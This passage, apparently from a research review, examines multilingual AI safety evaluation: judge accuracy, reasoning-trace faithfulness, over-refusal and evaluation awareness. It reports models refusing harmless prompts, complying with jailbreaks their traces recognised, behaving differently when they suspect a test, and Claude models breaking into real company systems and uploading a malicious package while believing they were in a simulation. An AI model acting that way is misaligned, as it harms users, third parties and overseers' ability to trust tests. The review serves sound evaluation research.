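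NAAIMES also says evaluators should use the same criteria and graders for everything they compare. This is sensible but insufficient, because the same judge can make different mistakes in Yoruba and English. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and attack method. The equivalent for multilingual tests is to report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each language.

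Native speakers should grade the answers for these checks without seeing the judge's verdicts. To check whether Yoruba-speaking graders are stricter than English-speaking ones, testers could translate a set of answers into both languages and have both groups grade them. Any consistent difference in their grades would come from the graders or the translation, not the model.

The sample also needs enough harmful answers. If the true failure rate is 5%, a random sample of 200 answers will contain about ten. A judge that flags nine of the ten could have a true sensitivity from about 60% to 98%. Testers can get a more precise estimate by having people grade every answer the judge flags and a large random sample of those it passes, then weighting each group by its share of all the answers.

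Results should be reported separately for each type of harm as well as each language. In the joint exercise, the average gap between French and English was only about one percentage point for both models. But the models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking, and neither difference was visible in the average. Splitting the results this way requires more prompts. The privacy set had only 36, so a gap of 6 to 8 points amounts to two or three answers and could be chance. The jailbreaking set had 251, so its gap amounts to 20 to 25 answers and is much less likely to be chance.

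## Does a model's written reasoning explain its failures across languages?

Many models write a reasoning trace before they answer. If the library's chatbot gives away an ending in Yoruba, its trace might show that it took "murderer" to mean "author", that it understood the question but misapplied the rule, or that it planned to refuse and then answered anyway. Each problem needs a different fix, and an attack success rate doesn't distinguish between them.

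A model's written reasoning may not support the answer that follows it. Testers check this by hiding the answer and working out which answer the reasoning supports. Even when that matches the model's answer, the model may have reached it in some other way, so testers also alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Most of this research uses exam questions, which have known right answers, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals.

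### Whether the trace supports the answer

*Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 65,000 reasoning traces from six models answering multiple-choice questions about history, politics and world facts in English and five other languages. The researchers translated the non-English traces into English and removed the final answers. A judge model, Llama-4-Scout, then picked the option that each trace supported, or none if the trace was inconclusive. The table shows how often the judge's choice differed from the model's actual answer, averaged over the six models.

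| Language | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.4% | 1.4% | 9.7% |
| Spanish | 3.1% | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Ukrainian | 3.6% | 1.3% | 13.9% |
| Arabic | 4.9% | 1.5% | 18.2% |
| Hindi | 6.2% | 1.9% | 21.4% |
| Korean | 10.9% | 7.9% | 22.5% |

For five of the six models, mismatches were at least twice as common in the four languages with non-Latin scripts as in English and Spanish. Script may not be the reason, though. Ukrainian uses Cyrillic, but its rate is much closer to Spanish's than to Korean's. Without Korean, the average for non-Latin scripts falls from 2.3 times the Latin average to 1.8 times.

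Ovalle and colleagues warn that models can get the right answer for the wrong reasons. In these results, this happens mainly in Korean. In the other five languages, between 1.3% and 1.9% of right answers had a mismatched trace, so most of the difference between those languages comes from wrong answers. Translation problems could explain the Korean figure, since the only reported check of the translations covered 30 Spanish examples and found errors in two. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) warns that a translator asked to translate a reasoning trace returns a tidy summary, which could hide a gap in the reasoning or drop a step that the answer needs.

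The judge is a bigger weakness. On 24 traces where two people agreed about the supported answer, the judge matched their answer only 15 times. Its error rate was therefore 37.5% in a test meant to detect mismatch rates of 2% to 11%, although the small sample may have contained unusually hard cases. The judge also appears to have made a mistake in one published example, a Ukrainian trace about population growth. The reasoning rejects option A and supports option D, but the judge recorded A. The differences between languages are more believable than the rates because the judge received every trace in English.

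The team also classified the errors, using categories it developed by reading about 100 traces. The most common were ambiguous facts (24%), unsupported claims (23%) and leaps of logic (18%). Others included contradictions, traces that ended with two answers, and garbled language. The first two categories may partly reflect the questions, since a trace about a historical date can do little more than state the date. Qwen3-32B in its extended reasoning mode had the lowest mismatch rate in five of the six languages, but the judge found unsupported claims in 27% of its Korean and Ukrainian responses, compared with 18% in the other languages.

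Traces can also differ between languages when both answers are right. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared the traces behind correct answers from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, in seven languages. Each step of one trace was matched to the most similar step of the other. A score of 0 meant the steps were no more alike than sentences about unrelated questions, and 1 meant they were about as alike as a sentence and its translation. Average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.63.

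Some of this variation would occur within any one language, because a model rarely solves a problem the same way twice. But two English traces for reworded versions of a question were more alike than an English trace and its counterpart in another language. Sun and colleagues treat the differences as divergence rather than error, since there may be several good ways to solve a problem. A red-teamer therefore can't rely on the English trace alone to know what a Hindi speaker will read.

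### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, swapped reasoning traces between languages. They first had to get the models to reason in the right language, because models told to think in Bengali often think in English. Starting the trace with a short Bengali phrase was more effective than an instruction, but it made the answers worse. For R1-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized open model, accuracy on general knowledge questions in Bengali fell from 56% to 34% when the share of its reasoning in Bengali rose from 2% to 94%.

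For the swap, the team used 250 school maths problems in 11 languages. The model received a problem in one language and a trace that it had written for the same problem in another, then gave an answer. These are R1-Qwen-14B's results for Chinese and Telugu:

| Language of the problem | Language of the trace | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese | 87% |
| Chinese | Telugu | 40% |
| Telugu | Telugu | 38% |
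| Telugu | Chinese | 87% |

Accuracy depended almost entirely on the trace, so the model's difficulty with Telugu arose before it wrote the final answer. The swap does not show why the Telugu traces were worse. The model may have misread the problems, or it may have understood them and calculated badly. The 87% in the last row does not prove that it understood Telugu either, because a Chinese trace contains a worked solution that the model could copy.

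Zhao and colleagues also translated the traces into English before swapping them, to see whether the model could use the same reasoning better in English. When problems kept their own traces, translation raised accuracy only from 26% to 28% on Swahili problems and lowered it from 38% to 34% on Telugu problems. The main problem seems to be the content of the traces rather than their language.

In another test, the team changed a number in the last sentence of each trace. R1-Qwen-32B repeated the wrong number in 12% of its English answers, 43% of its German ones and 60% of its Swahili ones. This suggests that R1-Qwen-32B relied on the trace much less in English than in the other two languages, but the smaller R1-Llama-8B repeated the wrong number more often in English (52%) than in Swahili (33%). The two Qwen3 models rarely repeated it in any language, perhaps because the problems were in their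 training data.

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, suggest that a model relies on its written reasoning when it can't recall the answer. They tested four small open models in eight languages, replacing one word in each piece of reasoning with its opposite. On knowledge questions, this changed the probability of the model's original answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. On maths and logic questions, where the model has to work out the answer whatever the language, the average effect was no larger in low-resource languages.

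The 35% calls for some caution, because the models produced a usable trace and answer for only 35% of the Yoruba questions, compared with 97% in English. But the difference also appeared among knowledge questions where a model gave usable responses in both languages. Among these questions, the altered word changed the chosen answer in Yoruba alone 80 times and in English alone 9 times.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to monitor models by reading their traces in low-resource languages. However, even when an answer depends on the trace, the trace can leave out something important. Other research from 2026 suggests that traces are a less reliable guide to a model's behaviour in some languages than in others.

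### Questions that lack enough information

The question "A library owns 40 novels and lends some of them out. How many are left?" has no answer, and the right response is to say so. Models face a similar problem when a user asks about the legal drinking age without naming a country. Testing them on maths problems is simpler, because people can agree on which ones have a solution.

In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) translated ReliableMath, an English collection of math problems, into French and Greek. It contains 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions that lack an essential fact or contain a contradiction. They wanted to know whether models fail to notice that a problem is unsolvable, or notice but try to solve it anyway.

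The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from a model's internal numbers whether a problem was solvable. They also used a judge model to classify whether the written reasoning treated the problem as solvable. The table shows how often the probe's and judge's results matched on the unsolvable problems. In each cell, the first figure is for a prompt that only asked for a solution, and the second is for one that also allowed the model to call the problem unsolvable.

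| Model | English | French | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 27% → 76% | 25% → 79% | 29% → 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 51% → 80% | 52% → 82% | 51% → 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% → 51% | 37% → 51% | 31% → 52% |

The wording of the prompt mattered far more than the language. With the first prompt, Gemma usually tried to solve problems even when its internal activations indicated that they had no solution. This looks more like a failure to say that a problem is unsolvable than a failure to recognize it, and it was about as common in English as in Greek. A single probe for all three languages also worked at least as well as separate ones, which suggests that the models represent solvability in much the same way in each language. Similarly, *Shared Doubt* (2026) reports that a confidence probe trained in one language can predict whether answers in others are correct.

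Zoumpoulidi and colleagues conclude that multilingual models are less faithful in English, meaning that what they write matches the internal signal less often. The differences are small. Across all problems and both prompts, agreement was 61.2% in English and 62.6% in Greek for Gemma, and 71.2% and 72.3% for Qwen3-30B. For Llama-3.1-8B, agreement was higher in English. The probe was less accurate in Greek for most models, which could affect the agreement rate. It was also trained on the correct labels, so it shows that information about solvability is present in the model, not that the model uses it.

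Allowing models to call a problem unsolvable led them to reject some solvable ones. Gemma and the Qwen3 models made this mistake more often in French and Greek than in English. Two versions of Llama that other developers had adapted to French or Greek correctly identified more unsolvable problems in their new language, but they also rejected more solvable ones. This resembles over-refusal, and testers can detect it in the same way, by including solvable twins of the unsolvable problems.

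### Confidence and how people read it

A model should indicate when its answer is uncertain. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of estimating a model's confidence across 22 languages. A good estimate is high for right answers and low for wrong ones, so a product can withhold answers with low estimates. The best estimates for smaller models came from the probabilities they assigned to their words, while for larger models, asking the model how confident it was worked better.

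Estimates were normally worse in low-resource languages, but the gap closed when the model was asked in the low-resource language and reasoned in English. Alfarano and colleagues conclude that the models mostly understood the questions but had difficulty generating text. R1-Qwen-14B's results in Bengali also suggest this. But "generating text" includes both working out an answer and putting it into words, so this result doesn't distinguish poor reasoning from poor expression.

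Reasoning in English also has limits as a remedy. A Bengali speaker who doesn't read English can't check an English trace, and reasoning in English won't give a model local knowledge it lacks. *MultiNRC* (2025), which uses questions written by native speakers, found that translating those questions into English helped models with maths but made almost no difference, on average, to their answers about culture.

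Even if a model's estimate of its own uncertainty is accurate, its answer must convey that uncertainty to the user. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted three models from 2024 to include a phrase such as "I think" or "definitely" in each answer. The table shows GPT-4o's error rate among answers with strongly confident wording, and how often people in a separate experiment chose to rely on such wording instead of looking the answer up.

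| Language | Confident answers that were wrong | People relied on confident wording | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

The last column estimates the chance that a confidently worded answer is wrong and the reader accepts it. The estimate is about 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. It assumes that people are equally likely to trust right and wrong answers, which is reasonable because they saw only the opening words of an answer to a difficult geography question. But the error rates come from a general knowledge test, so the estimate combines results from two different sets of questions.

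GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases expressed weak confidence. This may not protect Japanese speakers, since the same bilingual people relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. That is presumably because hedging is a normal part of polite Japanese and carries less information. The 11.7% figure applies only to strongly worded answers, which were no more common in Japanese than in English, so it doesn't show that Japanese speakers are misled more often overall.

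Red-teamers therefore can't assume that a translated warning will have the same effect as the original. If the library's chatbot says "I think it closes at six" in Japanese, a grader may count the answer as suitably cautious while the reader takes it as fact. Only a test with Japanese readers would reveal the difference.

### When the trace recognises a trick and the model complies

In ROK-FORTRESS, Lee and colleagues had safety results and reasoning traces for the same prompts, so they could examine refusals directly. They found 2,872 pairs in which a model answered one version of a task safely and the other unsafely. The versions differed in language in 1,048 pairs and in setting in 1,824. Traces were visible for 1,565 of the pairs. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, labelled whether the trace, the answer, both or neither showed awareness of the adversarial tactic, such as role-play.

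In about a third of the cases, the model identified the tactic in its trace but complied anyway. In one English example, it wrote in the trace that it should not help, then gave the harmful information in its answer. It refused the Korean version. Poor comprehension does not explain these failures, which resemble the earlier finding that small models can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

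The type of failure also seemed to vary by language, with models missing the trick more often when they failed only in Korean than when they failed only in English. When a model complied in English but refused in Korean, awareness of the trick appeared only in the trace in 36.8% of cases and nowhere in 33.8%. When it complied in Korean but refused in English, the figures were 20.5% and 48.2%. Lee and colleagues suggest that models that recognize the trick refuse more reliably in Korean.

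This analysis is observational, as Lee and colleagues stress, so it cannot show what caused the difference. It covers only tasks on which a model's behaviour changed between versions, so "a third" is not the share of all harmful answers that follow a warning in the trace. It excludes models without visible traces, and people did not write the labels. A sentence about a trick may also appear in a model's trace without influencing what the model does next.

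Similar caution applies to the finding that Korean names, places or institutions influenced the outcome in 88.5% of the pairs that differed in setting. The team had changed those details, so the labelling model had little else to identify as an influence.

### Separating comprehension, reasoning and expression

To find out why a model fails in Yoruba, testers could change the language of the question, the reasoning and the answer one at a time. The table gives invented scores for three models, each with a single weakness. All three get 90% of the questions right when everything is in English.

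| Question | Reasoning | Answer | Poor comprehension | Poor reasoning | Poor expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | English | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Yoruba | English | English | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Yoruba | Yoruba | English | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Yoruba | Yoruba | Yoruba | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A tester who compared only the top and bottom rows could not tell the first two models apart. The second row distinguishes them, because a model that understands Yoruba but reasons badly in it should do well once it can reason in English. Real models may have several weaknesses at once, and their scores would then drop in more than one row.

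Testers would first need to rule out bad translations. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) compares official human translations of the same school exam questions in 43 languages with machine translations. If a model's score drops only on the machine versions, the translation is probably at fault. Testers would also have to check that a model told to reason in Yoruba did so, since models often ignore that instruction. Supplying the facts needed for each answer would show whether the model lacked knowledge rather than the ability to reason.

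The same design would work for refusals, with harmful prompts and matching harmless ones in place of exam questions. In a separate conversation, testers could ask the model to summarise each request in English and have a bilingual person check the summary. This would test comprehension better than the earlier check on Grok's answers, which a model could pass by refusing without explanation.

Testing Lee and colleagues' explanation would require changing the traces. For prompts whose tricks a model had missed, testers could add a sentence to the trace that identifies the trick, or a neutral sentence of the same length for comparison, and let the model continue. If identifying the trick increased refusals more in Korean than in English, that would support the idea that models are more likely to act on a trick they have recognized when working in Korean. If refusals increased equally in both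 languages, the explanation would look weaker. If they didn't increase in either language, the warnings in the original traces probably had little influence on the answers.

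## Do models behave in tests as they do with users?

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, could make a model look safer in tests than it is in ordinary use. It could also distort comparisons between languages, because a model might recognise tests more easily in one language than in another.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without behaving any differently, so researchers have to measure the ability and the behaviour separately.

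In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured only whether models can tell tests from real use. They gave 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real chats and coding sessions to 12 models and asked them to classify each one. Guessing would score 0.5, and rating every test as more test-like than every real conversation would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper bound, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it unprompted. The real conversations came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

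In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that probes of internal activations could distinguish benchmark prompts from real users' prompts better than chance in all six open models they studied. Yet on prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which responses did. Testers who only read a model's responses could therefore miss most of its awareness. The real prompts differed from the benchmarks in topic and length, and Heidari and colleagues had removed the non-English ones.

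Neither study set out to compare languages. A model might spot Yoruba tests easily because they read like machine translations, or it might miss them because it saw few Yoruba benchmarks in training. Either would matter, as a simple formula shows:

overstated refusal = (share of tests recognised − share of real conversations mistaken for tests) × rise in refusal when the model suspects a test

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 10 percentage points more often when it suspects a test, and mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests. If it recognises 80% of English tests and 30% of Bengali ones, testing overstates its refusal rate by 7 points in English and 2 in Bengali. If it refused harmful requests from real users equally often in both languages, it would seem 5 points safer in English in tests.

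### Announcing a test in six languages

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studied the last term of this formula by telling models that they were being tested. It used 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Claude Opus translated the harmful prompts. It refused to translate a 200th into Hindi, so the team dropped that prompt from every language.

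Each prompt began with "You are a helpful AI assistant." One version then went straight to the request, to represent ordinary use, while the other four added a note before it. Four open-weight models answered every version once: Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Sarvam-M, which an Indian company adapted for Indian languages. A judge model labelled the resulting 47,880 answers without seeing the note. The table shows how much each note raised the refusal rate, averaged over all the models and languages.

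| Content of the note | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are logged to improve the service | +2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| Answers are logged, and a safety team reviews them against usage policies | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A configuration tag marks the session as a red-team safety test | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a formal safety test, and unsafe answers count as failures | +13.8 | +3.9 |

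The full announcement in the last row raised refusal of harmful prompts in all 24 combinations of model and language, and the rise was statistically significant in 23. The rise averaged 14.4 points in the Indic languages and 10.6 in English. Refusal of harmless prompts rose by 4.5 points in the Indic languages and 1.1 in English. The next table gives the refusal rates without and with the announcement, using the average of the five Indic languages.

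| Model | Harmful: English | Harmful: Indic | Harmless: English | Harmless: Indic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.9% → 87.9% | 83.1% → 92.5% | 1.0% → 1.5% | 7.4% → 12.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9% → 91.5% | 68.4% → 88.4% | 1.5% → 3.5% | 4.9% → 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9% → 84.4% | 69.4% → 86.5% | 2.5% → 4.0% | 9.8% → 13.6% |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4% → 89.4% | 79.1% → 90.3% | 1.5% → 2.0% | 5.4% → 10.5% |

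The announcement also narrowed the gap between languages. Without it, Qwen3-32B's refusal rate on harmful prompts was 12 percentage points lower in the Indic languages than in English, but the difference fell to 3 points when it was included. Some narrowing is likely whenever refusal rates approach 100%, but the result still means that a test the model recognises could hide most of a real language gap. Gemma refused more harmful prompts in the Indic languages than in English, and that gap also shrank.

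### Whether the models became more selective

A useful warning would make a model refuse more harmful requests without refusing many more harmless ones. Garg and colleagues conclude that the announcement was less selective in this sense in the Indic languages, but that conclusion depends on how one measures selectivity.

Dividing the rise in refusals for harmful prompts by the rise for harmless ones gives 14.4 ÷ 4.5 = 3.2 in the Indic languages and 10.6 ÷ 1.1 = 9.6 in English, which supports the paper's conclusion. But the English ratio is uncertain because the 1.1 points come from nine extra refusals in 800 answers. Subtracting instead gives 9.9 points in the Indic languages and 9.5 in English, so refusals look about equally selective in both.

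A third option is to compare the odds of refusal, which are the number of refusals divided by the number of other responses. In English, the announcement multiplied these odds by 2.17 for harmful prompts and 1.72 for harmless ones, a ratio of 1.3. The ratio was 1.2 in Hindi and between 1.4 and 2.1 in the other four languages. By this measure, the announcement increased the odds of refusing harmful prompts, relative to harmless ones, by more in most of the Indic languages than in English.

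The announcement had a clearer effect on over-refusal. Without it, the models refused 6.9% of harmless prompts in the Indic languages and 1.6% in English, and it widened that gap from 5.3 to 8.6 percentage points. If the models recognised an ordinary test and responded as they did to the announcement, the results would overstate both how often they refuse harmless prompts from Hindi or Kannada speakers and how well they resist attacks.

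### Awareness of a test or a warning to behave

The note about a safety team raised refusal of harmful prompts by 4.6 points more than the note about logging alone did. The difference was positive in all 24 combinations, but individually significant in only four. Both notes told the models that someone was recording their answers, so being recorded cannot explain the difference.

Garg and colleagues take this as an effect of evaluation, separate from monitoring. However, company safety teams also review real conversations, so the note could equally describe ordinary use. The note also mentioned usage policies, and this may have reminded the models to follow them.

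The same problem is worse in the full announcement, because telling a model that unsafe answers count as failures comes close to telling it to refuse. The configuration tag is better evidence of awareness because it contained no such warning and still raised refusal by 9 points, but it did include the word "safety".

Indic safety tests may also mislead by more or less than 14.4 points for other reasons. The announcement told models outright that they were being tested, whereas a model that notices something odd about a prompt may only suspect it, so an ordinary test could have a smaller effect. The "ordinary use" condition was also simulated, using harmful prompts from a public collection. If the models already took some of those prompts for tests, the experiment would have understated the effect.

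The team switched off written reasoning in the two models that offer it, so there are no traces to show whether the models considered the test. Models that reason before answering might respond differently. The largest of the four models has 72 billion parameters, so frontier models might also respond differently. A native speaker disagreed with about a fifth of the judge's labels in Telugu, but the labels are probably not a major problem in the other languages.

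An earlier experiment in Urdu adds little evidence. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B maths problems in two forms. The test-like form had a formal Urdu heading with an instruction to reason step by step, and the everyday form had a casual English heading with an instruction to give only the number. At the higher of two reasoning settings, the model got 16 of 24 right in the test-like form and 19 of 24 in the everyday form. At the medium setting, the order reversed, with 20 right in the test-like form and 18 in the everyday form.

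The experiment gives limited support to Ahmed and colleagues' conclusion that evaluation awareness is general across languages. The two forms it compared differed in language, tone and the kind of answer requested, and the differences in accuracy amount to two or three math problems. Adding a casual Urdu heading and a formal English one would have separated language from tone, much as ROK-FORTRESS separates language from setting. The experiment also measured mathematical accuracy rather than refusal of harmful requests.

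### Evidence that awareness has little effect

Other researchers have found weaker or less consistent effects. In *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, Jonnalagadda (2026) told six models that they were being evaluated, that safety researchers would review their answers, and that someone would compare the answers with their behaviour in real use. On a set of alignment tests, Qwen3-235B refused 5.4 points more often and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 6.7 points less often. The other four, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no clear change.

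This announcement did not warn that unsafe answers would count as failures, which may be why it had less effect than the one in the Indic study. The choice of models could also explain the difference. The only model that refused more belongs to the Qwen3 family, and Qwen3-32B had the largest rise in refusals in the Indic languages.

Jonnalagadda also compared prompts taken from tests with prompts taken from real use, without telling the models whether they were being tested. All six models refused the test prompts more often, by 7.5 to 13 percentage points. This could be because the models recognised the tests or because the tests contained more dangerous requests.

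Another approach is to change what a model writes about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding such remarks to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removing them, had at most small effects on the answers. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) help to explain why in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They identified the 5,000 neurons (individual units inside a model) whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the reasoning. They then held those neurons at the activity level normal for the other sentences.

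In QwQ-32B, this nearly eliminated remarks about tests and also reduced refusals. But the loss of these remarks explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall came more directly, because some of the same neurons also push the model towards refusing. Experiments that reduce a model's awareness of being tested and find that it complies more may therefore also have directly weakened its tendency to refuse.

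A model can remain aware that it is being tested even after researchers remove its remarks about testing. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied coding models trained to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a program uses) more often in tests than in real use. After the researchers removed every detectable remark about testing, one model still added type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model 65 points more often. Because the models were deliberately trained to do this, the result shows that unspoken awareness can guide behaviour, but not that it often does.

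These findings are compatible with a real effect in the Indic languages. A model's remarks about being tested may have little effect by themselves, while its recognition of the test, or a plain warning in the prompt, has more.

### What the model thinks the test is for

A model's behavior may depend as much on the kind of test it suspects as on whether it suspects one. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) collected 500 answers from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts from FORTRESS, the English collection on which ROK-FORTRESS is based. The model refused 35% of the time when it did not mention a test in its trace, 43% when it described a test of its abilities, and 80% when it described a test of its safety.

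An announced safety test might therefore raise refusal far more than an announced language exam. However, some prompts may look more like safety tests and also be easier to refuse. When Zhuang and Aranguri averaged the results prompt by prompt, the gap between the two kinds of test was 32 points, so differences between prompts don't seem to explain most of it. They also inserted sentences about each kind of test into the traces, but their results and their discussion are inconsistent about which kind made the model refuse more.

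Researchers may also be using "evaluation awareness" to mean different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of awareness in 37 open models and found that most of them did not rise and fall together. A model that labels transcripts well may not be the one whose behaviour changes most when it suspects a test.

A model that suspects it is being tested could even become less careful. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when doing so seems to have no real consequences. Something similar may have happened in four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them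 access.

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real, and uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, and that its own first report had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its beliefs. These were not tests of language, but they illustrate that testing can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is in use.

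### Comparing tests with real use in each language

Some of the uncertainty would be easy to remove. Researchers could repeat the Indic experiment once with a note that tells the model to refuse harmful requests but doesn't mention a test, and once with a note that announces a language exam. If the first note raised refusal as much as the full announcement did, the original result would mostly reflect models obeying a warning. Researchers could also ask each model, in a separate conversation, whether each unannounced prompt looks like a test. This would show whether recognition differs by language and whether it correlates with refusal.

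Neither experiment would show how models treat real users. To find out, a developer could invite users to share their conversations, remove identifying details, and send the same requests to the same model in a typical test set-up. The test would need the same filters and standing instructions as the live product. Native speakers would then grade both sets of answers without knowing which came from the test. Because the requests would be identical, any consistent difference would have to come from the setting in which the model received them. The developer could publish only totals for each language and type of request to protect users' privacy.

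The main difficulty is finding enough harmful requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 75% and 80%, testers would need roughly 1,100 requests in each setting, if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. If one conversation in 1,000 contained such a request, they would need about 1.1 million shared conversations per language. This might be possible in Hindi but probably not in Yoruba, and people who intend harm are unlikely to share their conversations.

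Over-refusal would be much easier to study because most requests are harmless. About 670 requests per setting would be enough to detect a change as large as the rise from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indic languages. A developer could therefore start by checking whether its tests overstate how often its model refuses ordinary users, even in languages with too little traffic to study harmful requests.
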